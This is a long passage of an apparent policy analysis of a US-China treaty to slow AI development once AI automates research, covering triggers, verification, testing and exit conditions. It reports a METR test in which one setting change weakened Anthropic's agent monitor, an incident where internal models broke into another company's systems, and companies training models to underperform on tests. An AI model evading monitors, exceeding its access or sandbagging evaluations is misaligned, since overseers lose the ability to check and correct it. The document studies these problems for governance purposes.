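If each country has its own trigger, the agreement needs a rule for deciding which country has crossed the threshold. Suppose a Chinese company rents American chips in a Gulf data centre and trains a system there that passes the test. China must stop if the agreement goes by the company's nationality, but if it goes by the location of the chips, the host country has crossed the threshold, and it may not have signed. American negotiators would probably want nationality to count, since Amodei and others already worry about Chinese companies using data centres abroad. A shared trigger avoids this argument at first, but the parties would still have to decide who stops the training run.

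Countries that host data centres earn money from them and have no lead to protect, so a slowdown would reduce their income and give them only a share of the safety. They could also attract researchers whose work at home had stopped. Washington has some influence over them because many want American chips. An analysis published in May by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers for access to chips, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. Washington could make those terms depend on observing the trigger, but Beijing would then see third countries enforcing an agreement on American instructions.

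MIRI's draft would give these countries a way to join the agreement. Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. They expect to add states with particular leverage over AI development, but want to keep the number of parties small so that the council can act quickly. While every new member makes a deal between the first two harder to reach, a state left out can sell its computing power to anyone who wants to evade the rules.

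### Who would want a veto

Each government would want the duties to start automatically when the other country crosses the threshold first, but would want a veto when it crosses first. In the three-month example, the United States crosses first and speeds up. If both governments must confirm the result, American officials can ask for more evidence while their companies continue. If the argument lasts a month, American AI makes the progress that used to take four months and Chinese AI makes one month's progress, so the American lead doubles from three months to six. China would therefore want a shared trigger to activate automatically.

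If each country has its own trigger, the two governments' preferences reverse when the second country reaches the milestone. By then the United States has already stopped and wants China's duties to begin as soon as a Chinese system passes the test, while China has a reason to dispute the test.

A joint panel may not settle the dispute if each country appoints half the members, because the vote could tie. If a tie keeps the agreement's duties from starting, each country has a veto, while if a tie starts them, either country can do so by making an accusation, as under a reversed veto. A chairman from a third country could break the tie, but each government would expect the other to pressure that country, and choosing the chairman could become the hardest part of the talks.

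A temporary hold might be easier to accept. A tied vote could stop both countries for 60 days, after which the hold would lapse unless the panel confirmed the result. A false accusation could delay the leading country by two months, but it would delay the accuser equally, so neither could use the dispute to get further ahead. Washington might accept the hold in exchange for a higher threshold, which Beijing might accept if it knew that the hold would start on time.

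## How could each side tell what the other's laboratories are doing?

The panel needs evidence to vote on, and AI research leaves much less of it than the weapons in earlier arms treaties did. A satellite can photograph a missile silo. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months and draws as much electricity as a small town. But research automation may add nothing visible. A company can load a better model onto chips it already owns and let it choose the experiments that employees used to choose, without changing how the building looks from outside.

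The experiments can also be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight such chips fit in one server and cost about $250,000 in 2025. Many ideas that work at that size fail in bigger models, so a laboratory eventually has to run a larger test. That test is easier to notice, but the laboratory may have done months of research by then.

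For now, governments can also monitor researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them matter to frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow the most important ones. But as AI takes over the research, a secret project will need fewer researchers, and eventually only chips, so one of the best ways to detect progress towards the milestone will become less effective as that progress continues.

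### Noticing the trigger and checking a slowdown

To detect that the trigger has been met, a monitor must establish one fact about one laboratory, probably a well-known one. The evidence is inside the company, in the test scores of unreleased models and the records of who designed each experiment. IFP lists figures that would help, such as how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

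Verifying a slowdown differs from detecting that the trigger has been met, because the monitor must show that nobody in the country is breaking the limit, even at sites the monitor doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into confirming that declared computing is what its owner claims and ruling out undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres. A well-placed employee could reveal that a company had met the trigger, but even honest testimony from everyone who worked there could not show that their government had no secret laboratory elsewhere.

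### Inspectors with access to the whole laboratory

The most thorough method is to let the other country's inspectors into the laboratories. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, propose that American and Chinese inspectors work beside the staff of the other country's leading companies, question them and examine the hardware. The inspectors could read, but not alter, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

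The proposal depends on how much companies already record. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies capture their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and also save logs of experiments and of the jobs people submit to the chips. If so, a company could let inspectors see its work mainly by changing some permissions. AI agents would search the records and pass anything suspicious to a person. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power and check whether they were research into new capabilities, how long agents had worked unsupervised, and whether an AI had started a training run.

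No other method would show so directly whether people or AI were doing the research. But Choussat and Khoja also suggest that spotting forbidden work may be "largely trivial", which looks too optimistic. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity and become much less likely to monitor them (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic was cooperating and wanted METR to find such flaws, whereas a laboratory under orders to deceive foreign inspectors could create them on purpose.

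Using AI to search the records is not yet dependable either. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had broken into another company's systems. They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

Whole-laboratory inspection also misses work done elsewhere. A government could move its most advanced work to a classified site, and its security services would resist opening that site to a rival.

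The inspectors would see nearly every secret the company has. Choussat and Khoja reply that rival governments can already steal most of these by hacking or by bribing or coercing employees. IFP agrees that companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced government from taking their model weights. But inspectors would have a continuous, searchable record, which is more than spies can reach. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the visits in which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand. However, reading a rival's training logs might teach an inspector how to build a better model, whereas counting warheads doesn't teach anyone how to build a better warhead. The country that was behind would learn more, so inspection could shrink the lead that a shared trigger is supposed to freeze.

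### Evaluators embedded in companies

An *embedded assessment* gives independent evaluators employee-like access, usually in the company's own offices. Amodei has promised to provide this access at Anthropic on a continuing basis. METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier AI company there in March, and OpenAI's chief executive has since made a similar commitment. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be embedded continuously and to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They focus on the risks of companies using AI internally, but add that evaluators could also check whether a company was keeping a future promise to pace its development. METR's autumn estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated is already close to what a panel would need to decide whether the trigger had been met.

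Within one country, such evaluators could settle most disputes. If an American company deceives the evaluators, American courts and regulators can punish it. For this reason, IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology.

Evaluators' reports are much less credible between rivals. Beijing can't prosecute a company in San Francisco, and would have to consider that Washington might have told the company what to show. If an American nonprofit published a reassuring report that the company had partly redacted, Chinese officials would see one American organisation vouching for another. American officials would think the same of a Chinese institute that vouched for DeepSeek.

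The safeguards that make companies willing to host evaluators are designed for evaluators who don't work for a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. A Chinese government inspector in an American laboratory would already be working for a competitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency addresses a similar concern by letting states refuse individual inspectors, but a government could use that right to keep out the inspectors who know where to look.

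AI might reduce what human inspectors need to see. IFP describes AI inspectors that would read secret material, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then erase their memory. Scher suggests using AI to review a laboratory's code, but notes that outsiders would have to confirm that the review ran every time it should have and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model. Both governments would also have to trust the same model, even though a company from one of the two countries might well have built it.

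### Tracking chips and data centres

Chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research that leave much of a physical trace, and few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. One option in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is for firms in this supply chain to document how they transfer and store components. Inspectors could use those records to follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. They would also need to enter Chinese factories, because TSMC's records don't include chips made there.

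Finding the chips already in use is harder. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest but might still miss around a million chips. That would be enough for a hundred secret sites of 10,000 chips each.

Satellites can usually find a site that draws about 10 megawatts, because it needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. These results assume no concealment. If a government tries to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected ones with 10,000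 to 100,000 chips.

A chip register reveals relatively little, mainly where chips are and who owns them. It is essential for checking a slowdown but almost useless for noticing the trigger, because it doesn't show what the chips are doing. It would also have to cover other countries, since a count of the chips in China would miss those that Chinese companies use abroad. IFP reports the White House's claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it used through a cloud service.

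Inspectors would need instruments to learn what the chips are doing without reading a company's code. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, and sensors that measure power use. These could confirm that a training run had stayed within an agreed limit, but they are less suited to monitoring research automation, because Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

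Scher proposes two further checks on a slowdown. Inspectors could review training code on the big clusters they monitor for unfamiliar methods, since a hidden laboratory would probably want to try its discoveries there. Evaluators could also keep testing each country's models, since an unexplained improvement would suggest that somebody had continued the research. Neither check would catch a government that kept both the research and the resulting model on secret chips.

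### Spies and whistleblowers

Governments can gather intelligence without the other side's permission. IFP wants American agencies to target Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, lead researchers and company computer systems, and to find out where rivals keep large numbers of chips. An intercepted message about an internal test could reveal a new capability months before the company disclosed it.

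A joint panel might not be able to use that message, because showing it could expose the source and the accused government could call it a forgery. The agreement could instead let a government demand an inspection without giving its reasons. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for short-notice inspections that a country has no right to refuse. No government has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, so the power may be harder to use than it looks.

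Arms treaties from SALT I to New START barred each party from interfering with the other's surveillance. That was workable when satellites did the surveillance. Monitoring AI laboratories would often require hacking, and no company could agree to leave its networks open to foreign intelligence services.

Whistleblowers can reveal both unreported advances and secret laboratories, and a narrow report need not expose much else. Scher proposes offering asylum to informants and their families, and copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But Baker and colleagues point out that the method depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Automation weakens the method by reducing the number of people who need to know.

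Domestic whistleblower laws mostly help employees who report to their own authorities. An American or Chinese employee who gave a laboratory's internal results to the other country's officials could go to prison. Both countries would have to make it legal to report to a joint body, and Chinese employees in particular might doubt that the protection was real.

### What is ready now

| Method | Could it reveal that a laboratory has met the trigger? | Could it show that a country is keeping to a slowdown? | Readiness |
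|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-laboratory inspection | Yes, at known laboratories | Only at known laboratories | Possible now, if governments consent |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, but a rival may not believe them | Only at the host company | Two short assessments by August 2026 |
| Chip register and satellites | No | Partly, since small or hidden sites escape | Mostly ready for large sites |
| Instruments in chips and data centres | Barely | Yes, for known chips | Needs research and testing |
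| Intelligence gathering | Sometimes, but with evidence that is hard to share | Sometimes | Ready |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes | Sometimes | Ready, apart from legal protection across borders |

Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown needs no new inventions, while IFP thinks that reliable agreements today would probably require intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres. Both can be right, because better instruments mainly reduce how much a government has to reveal, which makes it more likely to agree.

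Those instruments may take years to develop. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, even on an optimistic count. IFP proposes a contest in which teams receive small clusters of chips, make mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team has cheated.

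### Why monitoring has to start first

Monitoring must begin before the slowdown does. If inspectors could enter a laboratory only after the agreement was triggered, the panel would lack the evidence it needed to trigger it, unless the laboratory volunteered that evidence.

Other preparations also take time. To judge whether research has doubled in speed, a panel needs trustworthy records of the earlier speed. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if authorities track all new chips, they have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. Each year without tracking adds chips to that search. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can investigate an incident much faster if they already know the company's systems and their lawyers have agreed the terms of access.

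In Gan's model, a follower that secretly breaks out at the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch up, and the agreement holds only if the leader has about 6.9 of those months to respond. On those figures, a late start of a little over five months would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. Two rival governments could easily spend that long arguing over access to buildings.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that states will run a monitoring system before a treaty's main duties apply. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still lacks some of the ratifications it needs to enter into force. That same year, its signatories set up a preparatory commission, which has since built about nine-tenths of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material.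 They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. About two weeks after the first test, in 2006, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon. The United States and China have signed but not ratified the treaty, yet both host stations.

IFP cites Project Vela, an American programme for detecting nuclear explosions, as a model for government research on AI verification. Vela started in 1959, four years before the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

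The network took decades to build, and China's first station was certified only in 2016. Inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Sending data is also voluntary until then, as Russia pointed out in August 2019, when several of its radiation stations stopped transmitting after a fatal explosion at a missile test range. An AI agreement should therefore make the monitoring duties binding from the first day, even while the slowdown is dormant.

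Nuclear explosions are also easier than AI research to monitor without learning secrets. They shake the ground thousands of kilometres away, so a foreign station can detect one without discovering how the bomb works. People monitoring AI research would have to work inside the other country's companies. The United States and China have accepted seismic stations, but this is only weak evidence that either would accept inspectors in its laboratories. It is somewhat better evidence that they would accept chip registers and power sensors.

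An AI agreement could require those less intrusive measures from the day it took effect. Both countries would register their chips, put sensors in their largest data centres and protect people who reported to a joint body. A small joint team would also test each leading company's best internal model every quarter, seeing the scores but not the code. If a score came within an agreed distance of the threshold, more inspectors would enter that laboratory before the threshold was reached.

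Starting early would also give the two governments time to make monitoring cheaper. In Gan's example, halving the cost lets the two countries sustain a pause for about 32 months instead of 19, while doubling it means they cannot sustain one.

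## What would each side have to do once the trigger fired?

Once the panel confirmed that a system had passed, the easiest duty for each country would be to tell the other what its companies had built. Letting the other country test those models would be harder, and slowing down would be the hardest. The most detailed designs come from 2026 proposals for pacing American companies, and some would need changes before rival governments could use them.

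### Notification

Governments would need to report promptly whenever a company trained another model above the threshold, and to report regularly on how their companies were using their chips.

The prompt report could give the company's name, the model's test scores, and whether the company was already using the model for research. It could also include a *hash*, a short code computed from the model's weights. The hash wouldn't reveal the weights, but changing any weight would change the hash, so inspectors could later use it to confirm that a model was the one reported.

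The company would report to its own government, which would inform the other government and the joint panel. A deadline of 72 hours seems realistic, since the company would only be sending results it already had. The 72 hours should start when the company first sees a passing score, because a company allowed to finish its own checks first might delay reporting indefinitely. If research runs at four times its old pace, a company that takes three days to report would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in 12 days.

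*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offers a possible model for the regular account. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort them by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In one example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research. The company would also estimate its error rate and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities.

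Dean and Larsen want companies to face legal liability for false reports. A foreign government couldn't easily use that remedy, so under a treaty each government would have to be responsible for the accuracy of its own companies' figures.

The receiving government could ask questions and request an evaluation, but it should promise not to pass the report to its own companies or use it as grounds for sanctions. China would be unlikely to report a breakthrough if Washington could respond by tightening chip controls. The promise would be hard to enforce, because officials can't forget what they have read. A report would also show a rival's spies which company to target. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that merely storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable security threat, so reports should leave out where the weights are stored.

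Under the *Coordinated Pausing* scheme for companies, such a report also obliges other developers to pause. If every report between states led to a pause, governments would have a strong reason not to send one. Under a shared trigger, later reports would be easier to send because the limits would already bind both countries. The two governments might send them through the incident channel they agreed to in September.

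### Joint evaluation

Evaluators would need to test the models that companies use internally, since those are the ones doing the research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a rule for choosing which models to test. Testing would become compulsory for a family of models as soon as any version, even a partly trained one, was substantially more capable than the last model to complete testing. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models. A treaty would have to define "substantially" as a number of points on an agreed index.

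Neither government would trust tests written entirely by the other. Each could write half the tasks and keep them sealed until the day of the test, when the evaluators would run the full set on both countries' models. Sealing the tasks would also make it harder for companies to train for the test. A company might still train its model to do badly. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests two ways to catch this. Auditors could give the model extra training on research tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability, and they could use AI to search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to fail.

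The tests should run on the developer's own machines, in its own country, so that the weights never leave. The visiting team would bring the tasks, check the hash and take home only the scores. If the team kept the model's answers, its government could pass them to a company at home for distillation. The host could copy the tasks while the model was working on them, so the team would need new ones for each test.

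Tests of a model's weapons capabilities are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon contains information about building one, and a test of cyberattack ability may reveal which software flaws a government knows about. The two countries could limit joint testing to research ability and attempts to escape human control, and test weapons capabilities separately.

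Evaluating a new model takes weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* cites the European Union's 2025 code of practice, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent about three of them testing it. Research would continue during testing, and the new model could be doing some of it, so testing would give little protection unless the company also kept the model out of its research until the tests ended.

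annawang's proposal includes such a rule. After filing a model's hash with an auditor, a company could use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, for instance to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage. Between rivals, both countries' evaluators should have to approve such an exception, or either government could declare an emergency whenever it wanted to use a new model.

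### What a slowdown could limit

Governments would first have to choose a ceiling. *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause*, a LessWrong post written before the September summit, lists several they could use: freeze each company at its current level, let the others catch up with the leader and then stop, ban progress beyond a dangerous capability, or cap the number of chips that any one organisation holds. Freezing each company would preserve the American lead, while letting the others catch up would erase it, so choosing between them would reopen the argument over whether triggers should be shared or separate.

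The parties would also have to choose which part of AI development to limit, and companies would put more effort into the parts left unrestricted. A cap on the size of training runs, or a delay before the next one, doesn't stop researchers from improving algorithms or training existing models further. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors limit this further training too. Inspectors could measure how much more capable it made a model, and permit it only for approved purposes such as safety or medicine.

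A cap on research computing covers more of the work. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all of their safety research, so a company that disguised other work as safety research would be giving that work to its competitors. But people could still think of new methods, and better algorithms would get more out of the 5%. A company might also buy training data that someone else had generated with AI, though the AI Futures Project would forbid such purchases.

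Another approach is to restrict which models can do research. The AI Futures Project's version would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train better models and sell them, so the public would probably have each model before the company's own researchers could use it. Limiting only public release would instead give the company's researchers access first. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this unless development and internal use are delayed as well.

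Amodei's November essay proposes a shorter restriction on which models do research. A model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help improve future ones, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). A regulator could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement without human involvement. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment.

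Even a waiting period requires reliable accounts of chip use. As Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively.

Governments could also limit risk directly. The AI Futures Project gives the example of capping each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company could move quickly while it had good evidence of safety, but would otherwise have to slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best system if the assessors estimated risk well. Rival governments would find it the hardest system to adopt jointly, because the estimates depend on judgement and each government would suspect the other's assessors of favouring their own companies.

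### Why six weeks buys two or three days

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

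Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The table compares this with Lifland's estimates for waiting periods and Dean and Larsen's estimate for a cap on research computing that starts in January 2027.

| Limit | What companies could still do | Estimated delay |
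|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Research, further training, use of existing models | 2–3 days |
| New models wait 14 days before doing research | Research with slightly older models | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| New models wait 60–90 days | Research with older models | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
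| Capability research gets at most 15% of computing power | Research within the cap, better algorithms | About a year |

The estimates are uncertain, and those for waiting periods assume that companies apply them to every improved model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results for waiting periods, but it uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not independent confirmation.

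Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay, because it affects one stage of development. Anthropic's researchers and existing models can keep finding better methods while the training run is on hold. The company can use those methods in January, so the run may produce a better model than it would have in November.

Amodei called the delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. These gaps are a reasonable measure of what Anthropic might lose if its next product comes out six weeks late, but not of how much time everyone else gains. If another company reaches the dangerous capability first, the world may gain nothing from Anthropic's restraint.

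A joint delay would solve the problem of competitors who carry on, but it wouldn't make pretraining any more of a bottleneck. If every leading company in both countries started its next pretraining run six weeks late and changed nothing else, the gain would probably still be only a few days, so a useful agreement would have to limit the research itself.

A waiting period before companies can use new AI models in their research has more effect as research speeds up. Suppose that new models make research 10% faster every two months. A company restricted to two-month-old models would at first work about 9% more slowly. If research doubled in speed every two months, the company would work at half speed. A fixed cap on research computing, by contrast, gains most of its time while AI is less capable. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI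 can help more with safety. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about as good as restrictions on new models, or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

An agreement could also last much longer than one country's restraint. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted alone, but that an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary. He reads Amodei's essay as implying that a domestic slowdown might be enough.

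Safety research might also need less of a slowdown than these proposals assume. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can take computing power for safety work from its customers or from capability research. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51%. The best tested rule that also cuts capability research reduces it by less than one further percentage point. The result depends on how well safety research works, which nobody knows, and the model covers only one laboratory under one regulator, with no foreign rival. Still, the result suggests that a treaty should specify what companies do with their chips during a slowdown, as well as what they stop doing.

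### When the limits would end

A limit needs a condition for lifting it. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence and the environment, and found none that sets out how the parties would know it had achieved its purpose. The treaties mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early. Even that can cause disputes. Many parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty refused to recognise North Korea's withdrawal in 2003.

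Finke imagines that NATO's members and China agree to cap training compute, then raise the cap in steps as they meet each release condition. The right condition depends on the aim of the cap. Finke's July 2026 paper considers three aims and sketches possible tests for each, without recommending any of them as sufficient:

- If the aim is to prevent AI from escaping human control, developers might have to prove mathematically that a capable system meets safety requirements. Many in the field treat this as intractable. Alternatively, they might have to explain a model's outputs through a complete list of the concepts it uses internally, but researchers have no agreed, precise version of that test.
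- If the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse, paid testers might get a fixed time to make a capable model produce harmful output. In one trial, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases in a combined 3,000 hours. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.
- If the aim is to prepare for job losses and international disruption, each government might have to submit a plan in an agreed format. Inspectors could easily check that the plan existed, but not that it would work.

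Governments relying on the misuse trial's first result would have relaxed a limit too soon, days before the safeguards failed. The parties may also have different aims. If Washington mainly feared misuse and Beijing mainly feared American military superiority, a successful misuse test would satisfy only Washington. An agreement triggered by research automation would presumably aim mainly to prevent a loss of control, and the tests for that are the least developed.

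Finke grades seven kinds of release condition on whether they track the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when they have been met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave each state (sovereignty), and how well they have worked before (precedent).

| Release condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
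| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Several of these rules for ending the limits could make the pause permanent. Without an exit clause, a treaty normally ends only when all the parties consent, so a country that benefits from the limits could keep them indefinitely. If the limits end only when a global project includes a particular country, that country can keep them in place by refusing to join. If they end only after a period without incidents, anyone who wants them to continue has a reason to cause an incident.

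A government that could certify its own companies against a vague standard could end a slowdown whenever it liked. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the company to halt development after a critical finding about cyberattack capability "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". An Alignment Forum post, *openai has already ended an internal pause*, calls this condition circular and objects that OpenAI has never published the standard.

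Fixed terms are easy to verify, but they end on schedule whether or not the danger has passed. Companies would prepare for the end date by collecting chips, data and ideas. If the number of AI chips doubled every year, they would have 32 times as many after five years. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff when an agreement collapses, so it has proposed that each country be able to destroy the other's AI chips. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likewise thinks that halting AI progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers to adjust the speed as security and resilience improve.

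Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Progress in safety and preparedness scores best on accuracy, but nobody can yet write that condition precisely. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement whose limits apply from the start, and a new organisation that would use those years to propose release conditions. The conditions would have to address loss of control, misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

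Under Finke's proposal, a country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre to date, so that members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice.

This plan gives governments time to learn, and unlike the Moon Agreement it limits what they can do in the meantime. But a fixed compute cap could become much less restrictive over five years. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the estimate MIRI's draft uses, the same amount of computation would be 243 times as effective by the end. The organisation might have to lower the cap to keep the pace of progress steady.

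The plan also favours a government that wants to race, because it could reject every proposed release condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. If the limits instead continued until everyone agreed to lift them, a country that was behind could refuse forever. The parties could agree in advance that, if talks failed, the cap would rise by a set amount every few months. Neither country could then keep the limits in place forever or use all its stockpiled chips on the first day.

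## Would governments comply once the trigger fired?

An agreement that takes effect at an AI research milestone binds governments just when they have the most to gain by breaking it. A government that secretly ignored a slowdown before the milestone would gain a few months of ordinary progress, but after the milestone, the same few months could put its country so far ahead that nobody could punish it. A president could sign in good faith in 2027 and be strongly tempted to cheat in 2029, and officials on the other side can foresee this before they sign.

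### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Two states may both prefer a deal to no deal, yet fail to make one because one of them will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Rivals who expect to meet again can often keep a bargain by threatening to retaliate, but that doesn't work if the first betrayal leaves the victim unable to respond. A slowdown would have the same weakness if a few months of secret work could give one country a lead that the other never made up.

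Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself, and thinks shifts in power matter more. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later. But once it is stronger, it can demand better terms, and its rival, now less likely to win a war, will have to accept them. A rival that foresees this may attack while it still has a good chance of winning, even if neither state misreads the other. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised to stay out of the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He doesn't treat this fear as a full explanation of the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

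Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. If war destroys a fraction *d* of what two states are fighting over, and both care enough about the future, the declining state does better to attack when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, the threshold is 25 percentage points. A sudden rise from 50% to 80% would lead to war, but the same rise in three equal steps need not if the states can strike a new bargain after each step. Automated research might change the balance of power faster than governments can renegotiate.

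These are theories of war, but much of their reasoning also applies to a slowdown. After the trigger fired, the leading country would still have the system that set it off and could restart it at any time. A rival that doubted the leader's restraint could continue its own research in secret or try to sabotage the leader's work. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building it.

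Powell also shows how domestic politics can ruin a deal. A leader who is more likely to stay in power after winning a war may choose to fight even if the country would do better by settling. A president who had campaigned on winning the AI race might likewise benefit from breaking a slowdown that was good for the country.

### How likely detection would have to be

Whether a government complies depends partly on its chance of getting caught. Let *R* be the value to a government of mutual restraint, *G* the value of cheating without detection, and *W* the value of an open race. If the other side detects the cheating, the agreement collapses into a race and the cheat also pays a penalty *P*. With a chance of detection *k*, complying is rational when *R* is at least (1 − *k*)*G* + *k*(*W* − *P*), which means

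*k* ≥ (*G* − *R*) / (*G* − *W* + *P*)

The values in the table are illustrative. Restraint is worth 4 and the penalty is 1 throughout.

| Situation | *G* | *W* | Required chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating brings a modest advantage | 6 | 2 | 40% |
| Cheating could bring a decisive lead | 20 | 2 | 84% |
| The same, but both sides think a race is dangerous | 20 | −10 | 52% |
| Both sides also think a secret project is dangerous | 6 | −10 | 12% |

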